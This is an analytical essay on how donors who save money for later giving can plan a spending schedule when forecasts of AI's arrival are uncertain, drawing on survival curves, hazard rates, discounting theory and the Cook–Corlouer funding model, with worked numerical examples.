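# Planning long-term altruistic investment when AI timeline forecasts may be wrong

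## The donor's decisions and the forecasts behind them

Patient philanthropy means investing money now to give more away later. A donor who does this has to guess what investments will return and how good future giving opportunities will be. Donors who care about artificial intelligence also have to guess when AI will become capable enough to change civilisation. If that happens soon, money that is still invested may never serve the purpose the donor saved it for. If it happens decades from now, a donor who gives everything away this year loses decades of growth and probably the chance to fund some good projects that nobody has thought of yet. Forecasts of the date differ by decades, and individual forecasters have moved theirs by years within months.

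Older advice to patient philanthropists was mostly to wait. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, traces that advice to low discount rates, since a donor who values good done in thirty years almost as much as good done today gains by letting the money grow. The prospect of powerful AI within ten years gave researchers a reason to reconsider it.

Michael Dickens is a donor in this position. He made a lot of money at a tech startup and put much of it into a donor-advised fund, an account whose money he can invest but can only give to charity. He earns little now, so the fund may hold most of what he will donate in his life. In *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines*, he asks what his spending schedule should be, meaning how much of the fund to give each year. The answer depends on when AI will transform the world. He would give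 a fifth of the fund each year if he knew it would happen in five years, or a tenth if he knew it would take ten.

The date also affects what the fund should hold in the meantime. One reader told Dickens to expect returns of 50 to 100% a year from hedge funds that bet on AI. Dickens, who assumes about 5% a year after inflation, replied that a few spectacular years are no reason to expect more of them. Such assets could still be worth holding even if they don't beat the market on average, because they might pay out most in the worlds where AI comes early and a donated dollar does the most good. Choosing assets for this reason is called mission-correlated investing.

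The donor also chooses a mix of projects, some of which take months to have an effect and others years. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), lists new research fields, new organisations, PhDs and books among the slower ones, and estimates that a book takes about five years from first plan to real effect. A donor who expects AI in three years will fund few of these.

When donors plan around a possible date for AI's arrival, both its likelihood and its leverage matter. Leverage means how much good a unit of money or work does if AI arrives then. A donor can think early arrival improbable and still aim most of the money at it if its leverage is high enough. The research note *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* deals only with leverage.

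Donors who consider the future unknowable still have to act on some assumption about it. In its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the example of law school, which is expensive up front and pays off over a career. Anyone who enrols is betting that they will have that career. Likewise, a donor who leaves a fund untouched for another year is betting that they can safely wait that long.

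### Which event the date refers to

An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach some milestone. People use the term for very different milestones, so a donor who combines one person's date with another's definition can be wrong by decades.

The best-known label, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly means AI that can do almost everything a person can, which is too loose to plan around. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* arguing that existing AI already qualified. The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the term and forecasts narrower events, three of which matter here. An automated coder exists once the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same test for the company's entire research staff. A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts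 at virtually all cognitive tasks.

A donor most needs to forecast the date of a different event, the arrival of what Ord calls "transformative AI". He uses the term for AI capable enough to bring about changes on the scale of a civilisation. For example, it could take over from humanity if its aims were bad, or it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He picks this threshold because plans that come to fruition after it are likely to be badly disrupted. The definition is vague, and his three examples could easily happen in different years, but it roughly identifies what the donor needs to act before.

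The gaps between milestones can be long. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put the chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within one year at 30%, and within three years at 60%. His estimates leave a 40% chance that the gap is longer than three years, so a donor who treated automated coding as the deadline could spend everything well before it was necessary. The wording of a milestone also affects forecasts, even when the milestones sound alike. A 2023 survey of AI academics produced a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and of 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations.

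Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, adds several more events that people mean by "timelines", including the first large effects in the physical world and the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. For a donor funding work to prevent a catastrophe, the point of no return may be the real deadline, and it could come before any visible change.

### Reading a skewed distribution

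A serious forecast is a timeline distribution, a set of probabilities over possible arrival dates. A good example to practice on is the distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project held in early 2026, as Ord reported it that March. It covers possible arrival dates for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Kokotajlo's single most likely year (the mode) was 2028, though he gave only a 27% chance that the milestone would arrive by then. His median, the date with half the probability on each side, was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. It therefore began about three years before the median and ended more than twenty years after it. This distribution is right-skewed, meaning that it peaks near the present and has a long tail of later dates. The average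 date is later than the median, but how much later depends on how long the tail is.

Reducing this forecast to a point estimate means using a single date as if it were certain. "Four years" accurately reports the median, but Ord observes that nearly everyone would hear it as "between three and five". Kokotajlo's range was much wider, with a one in ten chance of arrival within about a year and another one in ten chance of a wait longer than 25 years. His best-known work was misread in the same way. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story of superhuman AI arriving in 2027 in *AI 2027*, and later had to add a note that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

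The survival curve and the hazard rate are two other ways to describe a distribution, and they are more convenient for someone with a fund. A survival curve gives, for each future year, the probability that AI has not yet arrived. The hazard rate is the chance that AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived already. Ord breaks Kokotajlo's distribution down by American presidential term, and both quantities are easy to calculate from his figures.

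| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of no arrival by its end | Hazard rate, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 72% | about 11% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 37% | about 15% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 24% | about 10% |
| After January 2037 | 24% | | |

In the row that begins in January 2029, there is a 72% chance that AI has not yet arrived, and a 35% chance that it arrives within the next four years. If AI has not arrived by January 2029, the chance that it arrives in those four years is therefore close to half, or about 15% a year. The hazard rate then drops, because if AI has still not arrived by 2033, the most likely explanation is that the problem is harder than it looked, and the wait from there could be long. A donor can use the survival column to plan spending. On these numbers, a grant planned for January 2033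 has a 37% chance of being made before the milestone.

The figures are now useful only for practice, because Kokotajlo's forecast has changed. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved his median for this milestone about a year and a half earlier. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at 35 to 65%, provided that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

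### Three sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because its author was unsure of the inputs or chose the wrong model, or because of something that nobody's model included. It helps to distinguish these causes because a donor can respond to each differently.

Uncertainty about a model's inputs is the easiest kind to handle. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a forecast of when the automated coder will arrive that uses just three inputs. The first is uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, which Kokotajlo put at 2 in August 2026. The second is the time it takes uplift minus one to double, for which he chose five months. The third is the uplift that would amount to an automated coder, which he guessed was 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings,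 or 21 months, giving a forecast of May 2028. If the doubling time is instead three and a half months, the figure that surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic suggested after a correction, the forecast becomes November 2027. Forecasters deal with this uncertainty by running a model many times with inputs drawn from ranges and reporting the spread of the results. The spread is only as reliable as the ranges, and the AI Futures Project admits that many of its inputs are intuitive guesses.

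Disagreement between models is harder to handle, because varying the inputs can't show which model is right. In the December 2025 post, Kokotajlo extrapolated the length of coding task that AI can complete. He got an automated coder in 2029 with a curve that steepens over time, and in 2034 with an ordinary exponential and everything else unchanged. Forecasters who share a model can also disagree about its settings and how far to trust it. The August medians for an automated coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland, a little over two years apart. Their 90th percentiles, the dates by which each was 90% confident of arrival, were April 2030 and October 2070, so comparing only the medians would miss most of the disagreement. A donor can weight each model or forecaster and average the distributions, and the August publication does much the same with three methods of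 its own.

Averaging does not protect against a mistake that all the models share or an event that none of them includes. This is model error, the part of a forecast's error that comes from the model being wrong and that its stated uncertainty does not cover. The AI Futures Project has made such errors in both directions. Its April 2025 model contained a bug, and the team had also assumed, without realising it, that software research would not get harder as it progressed. Fixing these problems, and choosing a less optimistic estimate of how much AI would speed up research along the way, moved the forecast date about two years later.

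The other example began in August 2026, when the three methods gave nearly the same date for the arrival of an automated coder and Kokotajlo took the agreement as a reason for slightly more confidence. Less than three months later, the evaluation group METR published an estimate of how fast Anthropic was making progress. From that estimate, Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI itself must be speeding progress up by a factor of about 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August distributions had put the chance of that by November at under 4%. A single surprise of that size is weak evidence that a model is wrong, but the forecasters themselves concluded that theirs had been, and could not settle on why.

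They had tried to allow for such mistakes. In December 2025 Lifland moved a median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown flaws in the model and possible shortages of training data. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. Both adjustments made the forecasts later, whereas the November surprise was evidence for earlier dates. Adding a few years for unknown factors is sensible if models tend to predict dates that are too early, but it increases the error if their dates are already too late.

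These models leave out some of what a donor needs to know. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible. A treaty or a government-ordered pause would therefore delay AI without making the forecast wrong, but a donor who had relied on the forecast would have spent the fund too early. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that politics, geopolitics and the economy increasingly determine how AI will go, and that forecasters have a much worse record on those than on technical progress.

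### Too short and too long

"Short timelines" means AI arrives soon. A forecast is too short if AI arrives later than predicted, and too long if it arrives sooner.

Forecasting AI too early and forecasting it too late harm a donor's plans in different ways. Suppose a donor expects AI in five years and gives away a fifth of the fund each year, but AI takes twelve. The fund is then empty for the last seven years, which may be when the best projects need money. If the donor instead plans for twelve years, giving away a twelfth each year, and AI arrives in five, seven twelfths of the fund, ignoring investment growth, is still unspent when the projects needed it. The donor's regret is the gap between what the plan achieved and what the best plan for the actual date would have achieved. Mowshowitz wants plans that work if the forecast is wrong in either direction. He calls a plan bad if it assumes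 more time than 2027 allows, or if it stakes everything on 2027 with no fallback.

How bad it is to have money left over depends on how useful money will be when AI transforms the world. Dickens assumes in his schedule that his money will no longer matter after the singularity, his word for that moment. If so, every dollar left by then is wasted, and a donor should worry most about a forecast that is too long. The philosopher Will MacAskill thinks money could do a great deal of good during an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research, because a donor could then hire AIs instead of human workers. If he is right, the leftover dollars may be the most useful in the fund, and a donor would most regret having believed a short forecast and spent them. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* disputes his view,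 arguing in part that humans in such a world would already have lost their influence.

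## How a distribution of dates changes the plan a single date would give

If money stops mattering once AI has transformed the world, as Dickens assumes, a donor wants to have spent nearly everything by then without running out long before. In *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines*, Dickens says that if he knew the date, he would give the same amount every year until it came, because early gifts can have compounding effects, late gifts benefit from better information, and he isn't sure which matters more.

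A donor who doesn't know when AI will arrive divides the fund among plans for the possible dates instead of planning for the average date. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in five years or in ten. Half of the fund follows a five-year plan, which pays out 10% of the original total each year, and the other half follows a ten-year plan, which pays out 5%. The donor therefore gives 15% a year for the first five years and, if AI still hasn't arrived, 5% a year for another five.

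A donor who plans on the average date, seven and a half years away, gives 13.3% of the original fund each year. If AI arrives after five years, a third of the fund is unspent, compared with a quarter under Dickens's plan. If AI arrives after ten, the fund runs out halfway through the eighth year, leaving nothing for the last two and a half years. Dickens's plan does better in both cases. Each year from the sixth to the tenth has the same 50% chance of coming before AI arrives, yet the single-date plan spends a third of the fund in the first half of that period and nothing in the second.

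Dickens also starts faster, at 15% instead of 13.3%. This happens with any spread of dates, because moving the date earlier raises the yearly amount by more than moving it equally far later lowers it. Moving from seven and a half years to five adds 6.7 percentage points to the yearly amount, while moving from seven and a half to ten subtracts only 3.3. Uncertainty therefore both increases giving at the start and makes it last longer, which a plan based on a single date cannot do.

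His full model applies the same method to a distribution of dates. Each possible date gets a share of the fund in proportion to its probability, and he spreads that share evenly over the years up to the date. The gift for any year is the total of that year's portions from all the shares that have not run out. He tried a log-normal and a Pareto distribution, both with a median of seven years. In the log-normal, AI is as likely to take more than twice the median as less than half of it, and the probability falls quickly beyond that. The Pareto has a fatter tail of late dates and needs a minimum, which he set at three years. With either distribution, the recommended gift starts at around 20% of the starting fund and falls each year after that, whereas a fixed date of seven years would mean 14% a year. A log-normal distribution gives that 20% if about two thirds of its probability lies between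 three and sixteen years, and a narrower one would start closer to 14%.

The Pareto version gives more at first and then drops faster, even though it puts more weight on late dates. This is probably because a Pareto distribution is densest just after its minimum, so years four and five get a lot of weight, and because the money reserved for very late dates is spread over so many years that it adds little to any one of them.

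Dickens compared distribution shapes in an earlier model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* (2021). An exponential distribution, which has a constant hazard rate, leaves almost no room for the median to be wrong by a factor of ten. With a median of 30 years, it gives about a 0.1% chance of waiting more than 300. A log-normal distribution can raise that chance to 5%, but it then assigns more than 99.9% probability to AI arriving by the year 5000, which is also a strong claim.

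### The general rule

Giving equal amounts each year is a guess about what works, and Dickens says he left out an explicit trade-off between early and late giving. The usual way to add that trade-off is to assume diminishing returns, so that the first dollars given in a year fund the best projects and later dollars fund worse ones.

Suppose that spending x in a year does x^η of good, where η is between 0 and 1. Doubling a year's budget then multiplies the good it does by 2^η, which is 1.41 if η is ½ and 1.87 if η is 0.9. Money in the fund grows at a rate r, so a unit held today becomes e^(rt) units after t years. The survival curve, S(t), is the probability that AI has not arrived by year t. If money spent after arrival does nothing, the expected good from spending x(t) in year t is S(t)·x(t)^η.

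In the best plan, moving a little money from one year to another can't help. An extra unit spent in year t adds S(t)·η·x(t)^(η−1) to the expected good, and each unit of today's money buys e^(rt) of those units. The product of the two must therefore be the same in every year. Solving for x(t) gives the rule:

x(t) is proportional to (S(t)·e^(rt))^(1/(1−η))

The donor then scales the whole schedule so that it uses up the fund. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which has its own more elaborate spending model, describes earlier models of patient philanthropy with similar assumptions: constant interest rates, diminishing returns and a low discount rate that allows for existential risk. Short timelines discount the future far more steeply than those models did, because the survival curve halves in a few years.

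Planned spending falls each year while the hazard rate (the yearly chance of AI arriving) is higher than r, the after-inflation return on investments, and rises once it is lower. A donor earning 5% a year after inflation should plan to give less each year if they see a 10% yearly chance of AI, and more each year if they see a 2% chance. One of Dickens's readers expected AI hedge funds to return 50% a year, which is higher than every hazard rate in Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast. A donor earning that much would postpone most of their giving. Dickens leaves investment returns out of his model and says he doesn't know how he would include a large expected return on AI investments.

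The value of η determines how strongly spending responds to the survival curve. At η = ½ the exponent is 2, so a year with a 70% chance of happening before AI arrives gets 49% as much money as a year that is certain to. At η = 0.9 the exponent is 10 and the same year gets under 3%, because returns barely diminish and there is little reason to hold money back for a year that may not come before AI does.

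### A case with three possible dates

For example, suppose a fund has 100 units, with η = ½ and no investment growth. AI arrives after 3 years with probability 0.3, after 8 years with probability 0.4, or after 20 years with probability 0.3. Eight years is both the median and the most likely arrival time.

AI is certain not to arrive in the first three years, so S is 1. It is 0.7 for the next five years and 0.3 for the twelve after that. Squaring these gives weights of 1, 0.49 and 0.09. Over all twenty years, the weights sum to 3 + 2.45 + 1.08 = 6.53, and 100 divided by 6.53 is 15.3. The donor therefore spends 15.3 units a year for three years, 7.5 a year for the next five, and 1.4 a year for the last twelve.

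A plan built on one date spends equal amounts until that date. Each year's good is the square root of what the donor spent, so the three-year plan spends 33.3 a year and does 5.77 units of good in each of its three years, 17.3 in all. The same calculation for every plan and every date gives these totals:

| Plan | AI after 3 years | AI after 8 years | AI after 20 years | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
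| Built on 3 years | 17.3 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Built on 8 years | 10.6 | 28.3 | 28.3 | 23.0 |
| Built on 20 years | 6.7 | 17.9 | 44.7 | 22.6 |
| Built on the distribution | 11.7 | 25.4 | 39.5 | 25.6 |

The plan built on the distribution comes second whatever the date turns out to be, but it has the best average score because it is never far behind. No plan for any other single date beats the eight-year plan, and planning for the average date, 10.1 years, scores slightly worse than planning for eight or twenty. The difference is larger in money than in score. A donor using the distribution could lose 19 of the 100 units before starting and still do as well as one who planned on eight years with the full fund.

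A donor who knew the true date from the start could expect to score 29.9. Using the distribution therefore closes a bit more than a third of the gap between the best single-date plan and perfect knowledge, without requiring a better forecast.

Dickens's slicing method does almost as well here. It spends 16.5 a year for three years, then 6.5, then 1.5, and scores 25.5. A donor who would rather not use the formula could use his method instead and lose almost nothing, at least when η is ½.

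The slicing method ignores η, and at η = 0.9 it falls further short of the best plan, doing 13% less good. The best plan then spends about 32 units a year for three years, just under one a year for the next five and practically nothing after that, so simply planning on three years is nearly optimal. As η approaches 0, the best plan spends in proportion to the survival curve, at 9.9, then 6.9, then 3.0 units a year. The same forecast can justify spending 30% of the fund in the first three years or 95% of it, depending on how quickly good projects run out. Estimating η is probably harder than refining the timeline, and a donor who spends months on the timeline may still take η for granted.

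Investment growth matters more when a plan has a long tail. Dickens thinks a 5% return is too small to change his model much, which is reasonable over seven years. But in the three-date case, with 5% growth and gifts at the start of each year, first-year spending drops from 15.3 units to about 12. Annual spending in the last twelve years climbs from 2.3 to 6.8 instead of staying at 1.4.

The rule still treats each year's projects as independent, so a grant this year can't make next year's grants more effective. It also leaves out other donors. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Dickens's model, expects other people's donations to grow as they get richer and more aware of AI's importance, and says this significantly influences his own giving. If x is the spending of everyone who funds this work, and the others will spend heavily later, one donor should spend earlier than the rule suggests.

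Dickens mentions a slow takeoff, in which money doesn't become worthless all at once, as another possible extension. The rule can handle one if S(t) stands for how useful a dollar is expected to be in year t, but the answer then depends on that usefulness, which is much harder to estimate than a date. In October 2026 Dickens wrote in his newsletter, Philosophical Multicore, that he had been trying for eight years to come up with a good model of giving now versus later.

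### Not knowing the hazard rate

Many people think of AI's arrival as a yearly risk, such as "perhaps 10% a year". If they are unsure of that number, planning with the average of the values they consider plausible makes late arrival look much less likely than it is.

With a known, constant hazard rate, the survival curve falls exponentially and works like a discount rate. *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018) explains why. A promised reward with only a 60% chance of being paid is now worth 60% of its full value. A grant planned for year t is worth less today in the same way, because AI may arrive first.

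Now suppose the donor gives even odds to a hazard rate of 20% a year and one of 2%. The first might describe a world where current methods lead straight to transformative AI, and the second a world where they stall. The chance of going twenty years without transformative AI is 1.8% at the higher rate, compounded continuously, and 67% at the lower one. With even odds, the donor's overall chance is the average of the two, about 34%. A donor who averaged the rates first would use 11% a year and get a twenty-year chance of only 11%.

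| Years without AI | Chance of getting this far | The same, at a fixed 11% a year | Chance that the 20% rate is the true one | Effective hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 64% | 58% | 29% | 7.2% |
| 10 | 48% | 33% | 14% | 4.6% |
| 20 | 34% | 11% | 3% | 2.5% |

The effective hazard rate falls even though both possible rates are constant. Each year without AI is evidence against the 20% rate, because AI would be more likely to have arrived by then at that rate. After ten years without AI, the donor should think the 2% rate about six times as likely as the 20% rate. Kokotajlo's forecast had a falling hazard rate after 2033 for much the same reason.

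With η = ½ and no investment growth, a donor who averages the survival curves plans to spend 12% as much in year 20 as at the start, while one who averages the hazard rates plans to spend about 1% as much. If investments grow by 5% a year, the donor who averages the hazard rates still plans to spend less every year, because the hazard rate stays fixed at 11%. For the donor who averages the survival curves, the effective hazard rate drops below 5% after about nine years, so planned spending falls until then and rises afterwards if AI still hasn't come.

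Peter Sozou worked out the general form of this in 1998, for anyone waiting for a reward that might never arrive. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* illustrates it with an animal whose food store may be raided and a lender whose debtor may default. When the true hazard rate is unknown, the decision-maker should average the exponential survival curves for all the possible rates, weighting each curve by the probability of its rate. If that probability falls exponentially as the rate rises, and the mean rate is k, the average is 1/(1 + kt), a hyperbola that falls quickly at first and then very slowly. With k at 11% a year, the chance of no AI after twenty years is 31%, close to the 34% from the two-rate example.

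A hyperbola also has no finite average date to plan around. When k is 11%, its median is about nine years, but its average is infinite because the tail thins out too slowly. The same is true of a Pareto distribution with a minimum of three years and a median of seven.

Economists reached a similar result for interest rates. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) considers projects such as slowing climate change, whose benefits may be centuries away, when nobody knows what the right interest rate will be. He argues for averaging the discount factors (what a future dollar is worth today under each possible rate) rather than the rates themselves. The effective rate is then an average of the possible rates, each weighted by its probability times its discount factor. Discount factors shrink faster at higher rates, so as the benefits get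 further away, the higher rates gradually drop out of the average until only the lowest possible rate is left.

His derivation also shows that if the possible rates are constant, the effective rate falls each year by their variance, calculated with the current weights. In the donor's example, the two rates are each nine percentage points from their initial average, so the variance is 0.09², or 0.0081, and the effective hazard rate begins by falling about 0.8 percentage points a year. A donor who is nearly sure of the hazard rate can ignore this decline, but it matters more the further apart the plausible rates are.

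Weitzman concludes that policies for the distant future should lean towards what would be best if the interest rate turned out to be low. Similarly, money set aside for late in a donor's plan, such as year 20, will almost certainly be spent in a world where AI is coming slowly, or not spent in time, so the donor should choose its purposes with that world in mind.

Weitzman assumes that one should invest in any project whose expected net present value is positive when future returns on capital are uncertain. *Should we discount the far-distant future at its lowest possible rate?* calls this assumption arbitrary and replaces it with a model of a risk-averse society, but finds that his claim still holds qualitatively. For a donor, the objection matters less where AI is concerned, because the chance of reaching year 20 without AI is the average of the chances under each hazard rate, whatever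 anyone's attitude to risk. It matters more for r, the return on the fund, which is also uncertain and where the donor's attitude to risk does affect the answer. The UK and France have accepted the general argument and apply declining discount rates, and *Declining Discount Rates* (Cropper, Freeman and colleagues, 2014) considers whether the United States should do the same.

### When one date is enough

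A single date is enough to choose between plans if, for each plan, the payoff is linear in the arrival date, meaning that each extra year before AI adds the same amount of good. The expected payoff then depends only on the average date, not the median that forecasters usually publish. Someone with no fund who gives a fixed sum out of each year's salary is roughly in this position. If the good accumulates steadily until AI arrives, this donor can compare two charities using only the average date.

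The fund of 100 units shows when using the average date gives the wrong expected score. The twenty-year plan does 2.24 units of good in every year before AI, whichever of the three dates is right. Multiplying that by the average wait of 10.1 years gives 22.6, which is the plan's expected score. The eight-year plan does 3.54 units a year but stops when the money runs out. It scores 28.3 if AI arrives on the average date, but its expected score is only 23.0 because AI may come early and cut the plan short. A later arrival doesn't offset that loss, because the fund is empty by then.

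Some decisions require a single date, such as when to finish a research programme. The distribution can supply one, but it may be far from the median, which is the right target only if finishing a year late is exactly as bad as finishing a year early. Suppose each year that the programme finishes after AI arrives is nine times as bad as each year that it finishes too early. The best completion date is then the one with a 10% chance that AI has already arrived, because moving the deadline slightly from there would raise the expected harm from one error as much as it lowered the expected harm from the other. In Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast, that date would have been 2027, three years before the median.

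### Why the plan needs recomputing

Dickens advises recalculating before each donation instead of following the original schedule, partly because the distribution changes as time passes without a singularity. But a changed distribution need not change the plan. In the three-date case, a donor who reaches the end of year three without AI has 54.1 units left, and the odds are now four to three in favour of year eight over year twenty. Running the rule again with these figures gives 7.5 units a year for five years and 1.4 after that, the same as before, because the original amounts were already calculated on the basis that later gifts would be made only if AI was late. Dickens's slicing method is slightly less consistent, and recalculating with it would raise the next gift from 6.5 units to 7.0.

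The plan changes when something happens that the donor didn't already expect, such as better evidence about AI progress, a fall in the stock market or another funder leaving the field. The donor also has to recompute using the current forecast. Someone who decides that AI is seven years away, gives a seventh of the fund, and repeats the calculation every January with the same seven years will still have a third of the money when the seven years are up. That is right if new evidence has pushed the date back each time. Otherwise, the donor should have reduced the number of years remaining each January.

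Evidence in 2026 shortened forecasts considerably within months. Dickens published his model in May with a median of seven years. By mid-November, Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thought the median for superintelligence was perhaps early 2028, about fifteen months away. Using that median in Dickens's method, with the same proportional spread, raises the first year's giving from 20% of the fund to about 70%. The shorter timeline also affects what the money should buy. Jurkovic argues that most people without technical skills who work on AI safety are pursuing plans unlikely to produce results in the next six to twelve months, and should switch to ones that could.

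This is one person's forecast, and it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A donor who thinks a slowdown is possible should use a survival curve that falls more slowly, and would give less than 70%. But a plan made in May and left alone until the following May would have missed the change. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that the AI Futures Project intends to keep revising its forecasts as evidence comes in, and a donor who relies on them can redo the calculation whenever a new forecast appears. Redoing it once a year is a reasonable minimum for a fund that expects to last decades, but too slow for one that may need to spend most of its money within the year.

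## The case for spending faster now

With a median timeline of seven years, Dickens's method already has a donor give about a fifth of the fund in the first year. Some donors and funders want to spend at least that fast, partly because they think AI may arrive within a few years, and partly because they think that organisations grow slowly however much money they have and that money available to donate today is unusually scarce.

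In 2026 some advocates of this view began calling for "unhobbled" donors, who give quickly, back risky new projects and publicly support political causes. They argue that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late, since money that becomes available in 2028 or 2029 may come too late to help. The latest forecasts make that more plausible. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, even the one with the shortest timeline had given only even odds of that happening before 2029.

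The argument that organisations need time to grow is harder to dispute, because it holds under most timelines. A new group has to hire and make plans, a policy group may need years to earn officials' trust, and new researchers need time to learn before they do useful work. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety work. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it gives this as one reason for moving quickly, since money organisations receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years. It also thinks most AI safety work is worth doing even if AI takes a long time.

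The claim about scarcity depends on a large amount of money that has not yet arrived. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Anthropic went public at a value of $1.5 trillion, and that its seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity was worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until next spring. Advocates of early giving expect the new donors to begin by expanding existing organisations, so someone who helps start an organisation this winter also influences where the later money goes.

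They add that some donors can fund work that the biggest funders can't or won't. A group that evaluates AI companies needs money from people with no stake in those companies. American law limits lobbying by charities that take tax-deductible gifts, so advocacy depends on donors willing to give up the deduction. The law also caps what each person may give to a political campaign, which makes many small donors more useful than one large one. Money already in a donor-advised fund, such as Dickens's, can't go to campaigns. Donors can still move money earlier through swaps in which one gives to AI safety now and another promises to support the first donor's preferred cause later.

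### How fast early money loses its advantage

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives a rough idea of how quickly the scarcity is ending. Thirteen funders expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, up from about $570 million in 2025, though the totals count some money twice and two of the funders have no figure for 2025. If a year's spending of x does x^½ of good, as in the three-date example, the last dollar of 2026 does 55% as much good as the last dollar of 2025. A donor who held a dollar from 2025 to 2026 would have had to earn 81% on it to do as much good with it.

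That calculation assumes the same set of projects in both years. If the field has grown, the real decline is smaller, and part of the argument for giving early is that it makes the field grow. But money is no longer the only constraint. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work, and it sees more promising projects than people to work on them. A donor who can find and judge projects without using a large funder's staff time therefore contributes more than one who only sends money.

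Advocates of unhobbled giving also complain that good projects often wait three to six months for a decision from big funders, though this is less true than it was. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute twelve days after the first conversation, and a typical grant there now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator.

### A model of money, research and influence

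In October 2022 Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a model for the Center on Long-Term Risk to find the best rate of spending. They imagine one funder who controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk and decides each year how much to spend on research and on influence. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI systems. Influence is how much control the funder's side has over the way companies develop AGI, through personal contacts or policy.

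The model tracks three stocks: money M, research R and influence I. With a prime for the change per year, and x_R and x_I for spending on research and influence, the equations are:

M′ = r·M − x_R − x_I

R′ = x_R^(η_R) · R^(α_R) + λ_R·R

I′ = x_I^(η_I) · I^(α_I) · c + λ_I·I

In the first equation, unspent money grows at a rate r. The exponents η set how quickly returns diminish, as in the previous section. Cook chose 0.3 for research and 0.2 for influence, so doubling a year's spending on each produces 23% more new research and 15% more new influence.

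The exponents α determine whether a bigger stock of research or influence makes the next unit cheaper. Cook set α at zero for research, because a larger field can divide the work but also takes newcomers longer to learn. He chose 0.3 for influence because he thought a good reputation attracts more trust.

A negative λ means the stock decays over time. Cook estimates that research loses 3% a year and influence 25%, so half of any influence is gone in under three years. The factor c is how much influence a dollar buys compared with 2015. He put it at 0.6 for 2022 and expected it eventually to fall to 0.02, as more groups compete for AI developers' attention and more developers appear. The decay of influence is a reason to wait until AGI is close before buying it, but by then it may cost thirty times as much as in 2022.

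The two stocks combine into preparedness, S, which in this model has nothing to do with the survival curve:

S = (γ·R^ρ + (1−γ)·I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the weight on research, and ρ sets how well one stock can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, while at very negative values the scarcer stock limits the result. Cook chose 0.3 because he regards AI safety as mainly a technical problem, but one that nobody can solve in practice without influencing developers.

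Preparedness then determines Q, the chance that AGI goes well if it arrives at that moment:

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve. Early units of preparedness add little, units near the middle add the most, and late units add little again. S₀ is the level at which the chance of success is 50%, and l is the steepness. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises

U = ∫ Q(t)·p(t)·e^(−dt) dt

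where p(t) is the timeline distribution and d, set at 2% a year, allows for other catastrophes that would make the work irrelevant. A schedule earns credit only for how prepared the world is when AGI arrives, averaged over the possible dates.

Cook and Corlouer's model gives the same best schedule as the simpler rule in the previous section if the funder buys only research, research never depreciates or changes in price, d is zero, and the S-shaped curve is a straight line. Under these assumptions, a unit of research bought in year t counts for every arrival date after t, so its value is proportional to the survival curve at t. Any difference between the two models' schedules comes from the complications that Cook and Corlouer added.

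### Results by date and difficulty

Cook and Corlouer solved the model for three median dates and three levels of difficulty. If AGI arrived in 2022, the chance of success was 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The harder cases also had flatter curves. The table gives the best average annual spending rate for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the fund. The figures in brackets are the improvement in U over spending a constant 4%, half on research and half on influence.

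| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (+37.6%) | 18% (+18.4%) | 15% (+11.8%) |
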